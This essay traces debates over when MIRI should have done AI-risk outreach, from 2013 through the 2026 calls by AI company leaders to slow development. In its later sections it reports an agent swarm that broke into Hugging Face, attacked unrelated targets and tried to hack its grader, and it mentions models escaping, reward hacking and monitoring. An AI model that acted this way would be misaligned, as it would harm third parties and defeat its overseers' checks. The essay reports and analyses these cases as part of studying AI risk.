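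The cryonicist may have been biased, and scientists might have rejected cryonics just as firmly if its advocates had kept quiet. The trouble also seems to have started with publicity rather than private approaches to scientists, so the history of cryonics is a stronger argument against seeking newspaper coverage than against talking to researchers. Muehlhauser found that the obvious ways to build a young field, such as workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work.

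One irritated reader on LessWrong, who claimed to be an AI researcher, said he had read all the arguments about AI risk and found them unconvincing. He told safety advocates to stop taking up his colleagues' time until they had something worth looking at, and said he would be interested in working code for a dangerous AI that somebody could plausibly have built by accident. He was posting from a shared account, so anybody could have written this. If he was genuine, an experiment might have changed his mind, though better philosophy probably wouldn't have.

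### What outreach takes from research

Yudkowsky spent several years writing for blogs and working on a book, partly to recruit researchers. The critic on LessWrong pointed out that this had apparently produced no full-time Friendly AI researchers. The institute's side replied that talented mathematicians and programmers were showing more interest, and some had started doctorates in AI, but there wasn't much of a research team for them to join. This supports waiting, because people who have accepted a warning need something to work on.

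Research can also be a form of outreach. At the October 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser said that technical research got MIRI much more traction with academics than strategy research did and attracted very able people more easily (Open Philanthropy). MIRI also gave up less outreach than it seemed to when it turned to mathematics, because other organisations had taken over much of its earlier work.

DNA nanotechnology, which builds tiny structures out of DNA, is an encouraging example of a field that grew through its results. Ned Seeman worked on it for about 20 years, improving the techniques and making impressive objects that had no practical use. By the early 2000s the tools were good enough for other people to do exciting things with them, and many new groups joined. But if MIRI had needed 20 years from 2013, it would not have been ready until 2033.

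Yudkowsky was probably more useful to MIRI as a theorist than as a diplomat, so the time he spent on outreach was a real loss to its research. Other people could have talked to researchers without taking time away from mathematics. The effort required also depends on what MIRI shares. Once someone had written a warning well, MIRI could repeat it with little effort, but it would have to adapt a safety method to each developer's system.

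### Who will build AGI, and when?

Muehlhauser wanted to reach the people who would be the top AGI researchers 10 to 40 years later, but in 2013 he had no way to identify them. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist, and most of the roughly 26,000 people who worked at those two companies and Google DeepMind in 2026 had not yet joined. Someone who spent 2013 trying to persuade every AI professor would have missed most of these people.

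But some of the people who mattered most were within reach, including DeepMind's founders and Amodei. MIRI (2014) listed Amodei among the five people at its own strategy meeting. He was a biophysicist at the time, so a search of computer science departments would not have found him. MIRI couldn't have known how important he would become, but this is a reason to talk to a wide range of able people rather than to wait. If the future builders were still students, outreach could begin with them.

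Starting early also matters because new fields grow slowly. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation put most of his budget into a kind of biology that had no name until he called it "molecular biology" in 1938. Researchers in the field had won 18 Nobel Prizes by 1965, and 15 of those prizes went to people the foundation had supported, on average about 20 years before they won.

In 2014 it was reasonable to think there was time to strengthen the arguments first. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. But this means the typical expert saw a 50% chance of it arriving before 2040. Outreach also has to succeed well before AGI arrives, especially if Yudkowsky was right that developers must build safety in from the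 start.

### No fire alarm

People who plan to wait need a way to tell when to stop. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no clear signal would ever come.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone did something about the smoke 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. He concluded that people hold back mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm, so everyone knows it is acceptable to leave.

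Yudkowsky expected many signs of approaching AGI but no clear alarm, because someone could always explain away each sign. After a computer beat the world chess champion, for example, people could say that chess was easier than it had looked. He thought experts wouldn't settle whether AGI was close either, because a technology can look decades away even to the person about to build it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

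Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often experts are surprised. He accepted that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right, but he claimed that an inventor who doesn't yet see how to do something feels much the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in which a program works out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%, and it rose to about 70% within a few months. The second prediction still held when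 Yudkowsky wrote about the panel, but the researchers had been far more confident about the next few decades than about the next two years.

Yudkowsky was arguing against the view that it was too early to do useful research on alignment, but his argument applies at least as well to outreach. Muehlhauser had hoped that AI researchers would become easier to persuade once the risk was clearer, but if people are watching each other for permission to worry, the risk may become much clearer without anyone reacting. An early warning from a respected colleague can help give them that permission, the opposite of the effect the actors in the smoky room had by staying calm. So outreach can help bring about the change in opinion that people who favor waiting are counting on.

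Waiting can still be justified despite this argument if the people waiting choose a date or a milestone in advance. MIRI could judge whether it had published more research or answered its critics better without a signal from outside. Yudkowsky himself wrote that if astronomers knew aliens would land in 30 years, a serious plan to do nothing yet should include a schedule of what to start and when. Muehlhauser had given conditions for outreach but no schedule.

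Some of Yudkowsky's readers suggested ways to create an alarm. One proposed surveying AI researchers about what would alarm them personally, so that they would have to take a position before it happened. Another thought that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, and that researchers might learn to act when AI passed an agreed milestone. Both plans would require outreach first, because the researchers would have to agree to take part.

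Yudkowsky was probably too confident that it would never become socially safe to worry about AI in public. The July 2026 statement by AI company employees suggests that it did become safe, at least when making a mild request.

### Changing the language instead of waiting

Jacob Steinhardt thought MIRI could improve its outreach immediately by describing the problem differently. He and Muehlhauser discussed this on 21 January 2014, and MIRI (2014) published an edited version of their conversation.

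Muehlhauser blamed much of his trouble on "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already believes and the conclusion. He would meet a researcher who thought AI was 300 years away but had read nothing about forecasting it. When he suggested measuring progress per hour of research instead of per year, since the number of researchers might grow, the researcher would admit to never having thought of that. Few of these researchers had studied the arguments and rejected them. They just didn't want to spend time on something that wouldn't affect their lives in the next five years.

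Steinhardt thought differences in culture and language were a bigger obstacle. He also defended the researchers, arguing that they knew how fast their own field moved and had no reason to think MIRI had better data. In his view, their daily work barely depended on whether AI was 20 or 100 years away, because they could see the next problem to work on either way.

Steinhardt would have started with the harm that badly engineered software already does. People were coming to rely more on autonomous systems, so somebody needed to work out how to prevent unacceptable errors. A researcher can accept this argument without believing in an intelligence explosion. Steinhardt himself disagreed with some of the first claims he saw on MIRI's website, such as the orthogonality thesis (the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal), but he still thought the safety problem was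 really important.

He also advised MIRI to show researchers a well-defined "next core difficulty", because telling them that a whole area mattered in the long run gave them nothing to work on. His favourite was specification, which means turning a property that people want into a formal requirement. Computer scientists were already fairly good at proving that a program met a formal requirement, but few worked on writing requirements that captured what people wanted. They knew it was very hard and saw no good way to begin. He thought a good measure of progress would attract them, because people tend to work on things they can evaluate.

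A commenter on the 2013 post by Fox and Sotala had noticed something similar. People smiled and nodded when he told them he expected the world to end, but they agreed and had long conversations with him when he told them that human values are complicated and hard to specify even in English. He admitted his sample was extremely small.

Muehlhauser had already drafted a document along Steinhardt's lines, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people disliked the approach because they expected it to lead researchers to work barely worth doing. MIRI's workshops had given him a reason to share this worry, because participants who treated the problems as logic puzzles could work all day on something very close to Friendly AI without producing anything useful for it. Nearly all the new progress came from people who kept asking how an AI would use the result. If MIRI didn't mention AGI for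 fear of sounding strange, it might recruit people who solved the wrong problems.

This is a serious objection to Steinhardt's plan, but it matters more for some research than others. Steinhardt pointed out that software that writes provably correct programs would obviously help safety, but the relevance of decision theory was much harder to see. He doubted that it was relevant himself, so he couldn't tell MIRI how to persuade AI researchers that it was. He thought it was best to solve the easier problems first and work up to harder ones. Muehlhauser agreed that this could produce useful insights, but said that a self-improving AGI was a different kind of problem from a self-driving car, because nobody could keep switching the AGI off, adjusting it and testing it again.

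MIRI could have tried Steinhardt's approach straight away, and it probably suited academics better. When Gates and Burns tested introductory texts on researchers eight years later, the favourite was one of Steinhardt's. But his approach would mostly have spread interest in safety methods. Researchers who accepted it might have made autonomous systems more reliable without ever hearing the warning that AGI could be catastrophic, which MIRI's supporters had found the hardest idea to get across.

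### When is work on AI risk worth most?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered when to do different kinds of work to prevent human extinction. He found one main reason to work later, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that another danger was worse, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much if done in 2014 as if done later.

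Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. A change of direction saves more wasted effort the sooner it happens. Early training gives people more years to use their skills, and early improvements to an organisation are useful for longer. New supporters can recruit others, so an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. Ord also mentioned research that has to go through many stages in order, but he was least certain how much that mattered.

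By this reasoning, MIRI had its priorities backwards in 2013, when it put mathematics first and left most outreach for later. Outreach is a way to grow, and a researcher who has accepted a warning can switch to whatever turns out to matter. MIRI's mathematics addressed one approach to one risk, and nearsightedness does the most harm to research that specific. Outreach for a particular safety method has the same weakness, because the method may not fit the AI that people eventually build.

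But Ord's exceptions support MIRI's position. He thought some early research could be worthwhile because it made the subject academically respectable, which could attract far more researchers. Muehlhauser wanted visible progress for a similar reason. Ord also warned that a movement could grow too fast, lose its core values or become more likely to collapse. If bad outreach can stop a movement's growth, preparing properly for outreach should also happen early.

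After finishing the essay, Ord added a point from the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AGI arrives sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, so each person's work will have made more difference. It is therefore sensible to do some safety research early as insurance, and the same reasoning applies to recruiting researchers. *Broad Timelines*, a later essay by Ord, argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. A community that does so can divide the work, with some people talking to developers now while others improve the arguments.

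### An example with 1,000 researchers

Invented numbers make it easier to judge the harm from a failed first attempt. Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers, and safety work can help only for the next ten years. Outreach now persuades 3% of them, and those 30 people each work on safety for all ten years. Outreach in four years, with better arguments, persuades 10%, but those 100 people each have only six years left.

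- Outreach now only: 30 × 10 = 300 researcher-years
- Outreach in four years only: 100 × 6 = 600 researcher-years

Waiting yields twice as many researcher-years as trying once now. But the institute could make one attempt now and another in four years. If the second attempt persuades 10% of the remaining 970 researchers, it adds 97 × 6, or 582 researcher-years, for a total of 882.

Now suppose that the first attempt hardens some of the people it fails to convince, so that they won't listen to the better arguments later. If *h* is the share it hardens, the total from trying twice is:

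300 + 582 × (1 − *h*)

This falls below 600, the result of waiting, when *h* is more than about 48%. The early attempt is therefore worse than waiting only if it puts off nearly half of the people it doesn't persuade.

The result depends a lot on the other assumptions. The 30 people who respond to weak arguments are probably the easiest to persuade, so they might all have been among the 100 who would respond later. The second attempt then gains only 70 people, and the early one loses if it hardens more than 29%. The same formula with other changes, made one at a time, gives these limits:

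| Change to the example | The early attempt loses if it hardens more than |
|---|---|
| No change | 48% |
| The 30 early recruits would all have joined later anyway | 29% |
| Work in the first four years is worth a tenth as much | 30% |
| 30 years remain instead of 10 | 33% |
| Each early recruit has persuaded one colleague by year four | 79% |

Ord's two main considerations point in opposite directions. If nearsightedness makes early research nearly worthless, waiting is much easier to justify, but even one extra recruit per person makes it much harder. The time left matters too. If only five years remained, outreach now would produce 150 researcher-years and waiting would produce 100, even without a second attempt.

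The early campaign might also distract the institute from research and make its later arguments less persuasive. In this example, trying twice is still better if the second attempt persuades at least 5.2% of the remaining researchers instead of 10%. The distraction would therefore have to cancel about two-thirds of the expected improvement from 3% to 10% before waiting became better. If each early recruit brings in one colleague, the second attempt needs to persuade only about 2.1%, so trying twice is better even if the arguments don't improve at all.

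Experiments suggest that hardening happens but is not usually dramatic. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which some conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found essentially no backfire. But these were factual corrections from news articles, while a warning about AGI is a prediction that also threatens a researcher's career.

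Research on "inoculation" is closer to the institute's problem. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire showed that people who read a weak attack on one of their beliefs, together with a rebuttal, were later harder to persuade with a stronger attack. Many experiments since then have found the same effect, though it tends to fade. A researcher who hears a clumsy warning about AGI and then hears colleagues rebut it is in much the same position as McGuire's subjects.

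The rebuttal of a weak argument may do more damage than the argument itself. In 2002 Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty found that people who resisted a persuasive message became more certain of their original view if they thought the message was strong, but not if they thought it was weak. A researcher who privately dismisses a poor argument may therefore remain open to a better one. This favours private conversations over public campaigns, where critics are more likely to rebut the argument in front of everyone.

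We can't infer from these experiments what share of AI researchers would stop listening for four years, because they measured average changes in opinion, mostly among students or members of the public and over much shorter periods. But they make it hard to believe that private conversations would harden half of the researchers who weren't persuaded, roughly the share the basic example requires. The lower limits of about 30% are easier to imagine after a public failure like that of cryonics. A direct test would be to give some researchers a weak argument and others none, wait a year or more, and then give both groups the same strong argument.

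## What changed researchers' and developers' minds after 2013?

Muehlhauser expected AI researchers to become easier to persuade once the arguments were stronger, safety research had progressed and the danger from AI was clearer. By 2026 all of this had happened to some extent, and the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for slower development. The changes came at different times, so we can look at what people did after each one.

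The danger of AI can become clearer when AI is obviously powerful or has started to misbehave. ChatGPT made AI's power obvious in late 2022, but the most alarming misbehaviour came in 2026.

### From *Superintelligence* to *Concrete Problems*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014 and contained no new experiments or safety methods, so any effect it had came from better arguments. Muehlhauser had high hopes for it. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 meeting, he was starting a reading group on the nearly finished draft and inviting people from MIRI's workshops, because he wanted exceptionally clever mathematicians to think about strategy as well as theorems.

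Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In January 2015 he gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. But he had tried to buy DeepMind months before the book appeared, so Bostrom can't have been the first to worry him.

Musk's money went to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn had founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. That month, the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who worried about AI, and then published an open letter. DeepMind's founders signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

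The signatories hadn't agreed to much. The letter recommended research to make AI systems do what people want, which hardly anyone would oppose, and said a good deal about the benefits of AI. They endorsed safety methods rather than the warning that AGI could be catastrophic.

At the 2013 meeting, Karnofsky argued that academics mainly lacked "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a subject by how much good the work would do. He thought many of them would do good research on Friendly AI if somebody could get round this. In MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky replied that many things were going wrong, both in individuals and in academia. In 2015 nearly 300 teams applied for Musk's money, and 37 of them shared about $7 million. This supports Karnofsky's view, although a grant can pay for researchers' time without changing their opinions.

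Two of MIRI's critics at that meeting then wrote the kind of paper they had wanted from MIRI. Amodei, who had moved to Google, and Steinhardt were among the six authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They used a cleaning robot to introduce five problems:

- The robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to.
- It covers up a mess instead of cleaning it, because its reward depends on seeing no mess.
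- Its owner has too little time to check most of its work.
- It has to try things out without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It moves from an office to a factory, where its old habits may be dangerous.

In a January 2014 conversation published by MIRI, Steinhardt had advised Muehlhauser to start from the harm done by badly engineered systems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" took that approach. It was also a test of Amodei's claim that academics need only a plain English description of a problem, and thousands of later papers cite it. In 2017 Amodei, Christiano, Legg and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind responded to one of its problems, how to train a system when its owner is too busy to check everything it does. They published an early success with learning from human feedback, in which people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing about 900 pairs of short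 clips.

*Concrete Problems* gave machine learning researchers problems they recognised. It offered few solutions, so it didn't persuade people by showing how much safety research had progressed. Researchers could work on any of the problems without believing that AI might kill everyone, so the paper's success is weak evidence that they accepted that warning.

### The theory that few AI researchers wanted

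MIRI made visible progress after 2013. It published a series of papers on what it called "highly reliable agent design", an attempt to describe from first principles how an AI should reason and make decisions. The papers covered decision theory, reasoning about mathematical facts nobody has yet proved, and how a program can trust a more powerful successor. If AI researchers were waiting for progress in safety research, these papers should have persuaded some of them.

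Researchers and developers mostly didn't change their minds after 2013. Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of the papers, and consulted its own technical advisers. The reviews suggested this work had little potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other technical research. Some reviewers were impressed by individual papers, and some advisers thought a version of the approach could be valuable.

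In 2017 the head of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work published his own estimate that a mature version of MIRI's theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build an aligned AI, if researchers did little other safety work. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches, especially training AI to reason from human examples and feedback. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case for the research, but had not produced one that persuaded them.

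He took AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm as evidence against the theory, but first he considered whether they had misunderstood it, since MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. However, the reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised parts of them. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Steinhardt had struggled with a version of this problem in 2013, when he tried to design a shutdown button. Since researchers liked some of MIRI's ideas, its style and position outside academia can't fully explain why they disliked the rest.

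He believed MIRI's decision theory was a major advance, mainly on the word of a few philosophers who had studied it closely, and it worried him that few other philosophers had taken it up. Good work can evidently go without supporters for a long time, so a lack of supporters is only moderate evidence that work is bad.

MIRI also had one success. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to release that result.

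So Muehlhauser was right that technical progress could persuade people, but only if they thought the work might apply to the systems they were building. They could easily see how learning from human feedback might apply, but not how most of MIRI's theory might.

### ChatGPT, Hinton and Bengio

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could talk to an AI model. That access was what changed, as the arguments for worrying about AI were much the same a week later and safety research hadn't suddenly improved.

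In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now expected it within 5 to 20 years. In May Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more.

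Both men had known the argument for at least eight years before it seemed urgent to them. They had signed the 2015 letter, and Hinton had once explained to Bostrom in person why he continued his research anyway. Hinton also had a new reason for concern, having come to suspect that digital intelligence was better than the biological kind. Thousands of copies of a neural network can each learn something different and then share it almost instantly, which brains can't do.

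LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw the same chatbots and kept dismissing talk of extinction. He thought language models understood too little about the physical world to pose that danger. He worked for a company that built AI, while Hinton had retired and Bengio worked at a university. Their views fit Upton Sinclair's remark about how hard it is to make people see what they are paid not to see. But three people are a tiny sample, and LeCun may have sincerely believed his technical objection.

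Later that May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hinton and Bengio signed it too, along with hundreds of other researchers and public figures. The companies had now publicly accepted the warning that the Singularity Institute had struggled to spread, but they continued to build more powerful models.

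### MIRI returns to outreach

MIRI cut back on outreach in 2013 and closed much of its research to outsiders in 2018, largely because it feared helping people build AGI. But in 2023 it made policy and public communication its main work. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in a strategy update in January 2024.

Pessimism about research was part of the explanation. MIRI no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, and saw little progress in the field, including in its own work. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also surprised some of its staff. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast for AGI was 9 years away. One forecast of 52 years raised the mean to 14.6.

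The other part was that people outside AI had reacted better than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. When Bourgon attended a Senate forum later that year, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. MIRI also thought Hinton's and Bengio's public statements had been pivotal.

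Muehlhauser had planned to do the research first and then use it to win over AI researchers. MIRI ended up doing nearly the opposite. It began its largest outreach campaign when it had nearly given up hope for the research, and aimed the campaign mainly at governments and the public. If governments wouldn't agree to a ban yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down AI development later.

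Some people thought MIRI was making a mistake. In the same document, a MIRI staff member argued that research was still MIRI's main strength. This person thought the most useful missing piece was a technical case for AI risk, written for government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies. A reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical work.

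In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which put MIRI's case to the general public. They argued that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them, can't control what goals the systems end up with, and would lose any conflict with a superintelligent one. The book became a bestseller. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, praised it, but the *New York Times* gave it a scornful review.

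Some people who take AI risk seriously also criticized the book. The philosopher William MacAskill thought it relied too much on a comparison with evolution and on a sudden future leap in ability, and that it treated any flaw in an AI's goals as catastrophic. Goertzel and Fox and Sotala had made much the same complaints years earlier. MIRI's writing had improved and its audience had grown enormously, but the premises that AI experts attacked had barely changed. The public was willing to buy such a book, but its reception isn't evidence that it changed any developer's plans.

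### Amodei changes his mind

Amodei's recorded views span 15 years, which makes him unusually useful for testing Muehlhauser's conditions. In 2011 he doubted that "friendly" and "unfriendly" would describe whatever people eventually built. In 2013 he and Steinhardt found it implausible that an AI trained to make people happy would fill the world with smiling faces. He was working on AI safety by 2016.

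According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), Amodei already thought at the start of 2026 that AI might threaten human survival, but considered it impossible to slow down because authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. On 12 September he published an essay arguing that developers must slow down.

Dario Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. In a CBS News interview, reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called the growth "exponential" and a warning sign. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do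 with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar motives and more ability could take over the entire internet.

Both reasons recall arguments from October 2013, when Steinhardt said that AI below human level would not hugely affect how people developed later AI, and Yudkowsky expected a powerful AI to come from a system that improved itself (MIRI). Yudkowsky's view looks better now, although the systems helping with AI research in 2026 are arguably above the level Steinhardt meant. The attack on the grader also resembles the smiling faces, because in both cases an AI pursues the measure of success instead of what its makers wanted, and being clever makes it better at this. But OpenAI noticed and nobody was hurt, so the incident is evidence for the kind of failure Yudkowsky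 described, but not for his view that the first serious one would be fatal.

Amodei didn't think he should have changed his mind sooner. He wrote that a slowdown in 2023 would have "made little sense", because the models were then too weak to deceive anyone competently or act on their own. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two of research on the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk. This is a stronger form of Karnofsky's 2013 argument that the hardest safety problems were best left until better AI could help solve them. The danger is that models capable enough for this research may also be able to escape, as models did more than once in 2026.

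His own explanation may be incomplete. He and hundreds of his employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned that week with a dire public warning. Pressure from his staff could have influenced him as much as the incident did. He also had commercial reasons to prefer a slowdown that applied to everyone, since Anthropic was among the leaders and was preparing to go public.

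Altman and Musk quickly agreed that AI development should slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the obstacles to a slowdown: their competition with each other and with China, the profits at stake, and opposition from President Trump.

### How much slower?

Amodei was more specific at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wanted a law requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

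The statistician Olle Häggström was appalled by the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he corrected the 50 to 85. He supposed for the sake of argument that AI needed six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, to reach the level that worried him. On that assumption, the waiting periods come to:

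- 14 days each: 6 × 14 = 84 days
- 60 days each: 6 × 60 = 360 days
- 90 days each: 6 × 90 = 540 days

The law would therefore provide roughly the extra year or more that Amodei said he wanted, while Anthropic's promise would provide less than three months. Both figures are upper limits, because people and older models would keep working during each wait. Investors don't seem to have expected the promise to cost Anthropic much, since its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

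Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the plan a step in the right direction. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiated an international agreement. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable.

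The clearer danger changed Amodei's statements a great deal and Anthropic's actions somewhat less. Gates's interviews in 2022 had also changed researchers' beliefs more than their work.

### Did MIRI know the right people?

Muehlhauser had doubted that the AGI researchers of 2013 would still be the top ones when it mattered. He was wrong about DeepMind's Hassabis and Legg, who were still among the leaders in 2026.

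His prediction was closer to the truth for everyone else. Goertzel, Wang and most of the other attendees of the early AGI conferences don't run any of the leading companies. Altman was an investor in 2013, and Brockman was building payment software at Stripe. Even Amodei fits the prediction, because he moved into AI only in 2014, when its progress convinced him it would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research.

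MIRI had nevertheless spent a long afternoon arguing with him. At the time of that meeting, Paul Christiano, whose work on human feedback shaped how companies train their models, was developing mathematics that had come out of a MIRI workshop. MIRI had better connections to people who would shape AI than Muehlhauser realised, but most of the useful ones were with critics and collaborators who had no AGI project, so a list of AGI projects would have included DeepMind but neither of these men.

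### What the order of events can show

| Date | Event | What was new | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Better arguments | Musk endorsed the warning |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference and letter | Respected supporters and money | 37 research grants |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Well-defined problems | More research on safety methods |
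| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Visible power | Hinton and Bengio spoke out, and MIRI turned to the public |
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | A clearer case for the public | Large sales and mixed reviews |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face incident | Visible misbehaviour | Amodei and his rivals called for slower development |

Interest in safety methods grew years before AI looked dangerous, after someone described the problems well. The largest public shifts in opinion about the warning came soon after AI became visibly powerful or misbehaved. This suggests that Muehlhauser's conditions apply to different kinds of safety idea, but the order of events is weak evidence of causation.

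The timing makes Hinton and Bengio a stronger case than most. Suppose each was certain to speak out between 2014 and 2023, and equally likely to do so in any of the 20 half-years. The chance that both would choose the first half of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, is 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 400. If one followed the other's example, the chance is one in 20. Either way, the timing was probably not a coincidence, and both men said that recent progress had changed their minds. But GPT-4 came out in the same half-year, so we can't tell from the dates which system influenced them.

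Other causes are harder to separate because they influenced each other. As AI became more capable, safety researchers had better systems to study and writers had better examples, so the research and the arguments improved partly because AI was becoming more dangerous. A list of famous events also leaves out the papers and incidents that changed nobody's mind, so it overstates the effect of every kind of cause.

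Surveys avoid some of this by asking ordinary researchers as well as famous ones. ChatGPT made the typical researcher expect powerful AI much sooner, but didn't make it seem more dangerous. Grace and her colleagues surveyed researchers in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2023. Between the two surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

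People may also need an argument to understand a danger they can see. Someone who had never heard of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal could have taken the Hugging Face incident for an ordinary security failure, and Amodei noted that it was easy to dismiss because the damage was small. Amodei had been hearing a better explanation since 2011. Christiano had known the arguments for as long, and by November 2026 he thought AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wanted developers to pause until alignment and security were much better, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

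## What do competing developers share now, and what do they withhold?

By late 2026, several chief executives of leading AI companies were publicly warning that AGI could be catastrophic, so the companies had little reason to hide that warning. They still had to decide whether to share their safety methods and narrower warnings about what their own unreleased systems could do.

### Open publication

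Anyone, including competitors and developers in China, can read the safety research that companies publish. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* offers Petri, a free tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models. A rival can use Petri without sharing the results with Anthropic. Anthropic has also reported that current models couldn't reason about malicious tasks undetected when a monitor read both their reasoning and output. This result could help a rival set up its own monitoring, but wouldn't obviously help it build a stronger model.

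Companies differ widely in how much they reveal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and the other six companies a D+ or lower. But these grades mostly reflect what companies tell governments and the public, not what they tell each other. A company could also lose marks for not answering the institute's survey or not endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

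### The Frontier Model Forum

Some safety information would help attackers if a company published it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group launched in July 2023, gives its members a private channel for this. In March 2025 they signed the voluntary agreement described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, which covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
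- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and the people behind them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons or acting autonomously

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum receive this information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A jailbreak works as a safety method because the recipient can use it to test its own model, while news of a dangerous capability is a narrow kind of warning.

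Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or fix a known gap through extra training. This rule probably works better for jailbreaks than for warnings, because a company that learns that a rival's model has a surprising new ability can't forget it when planning its own research.

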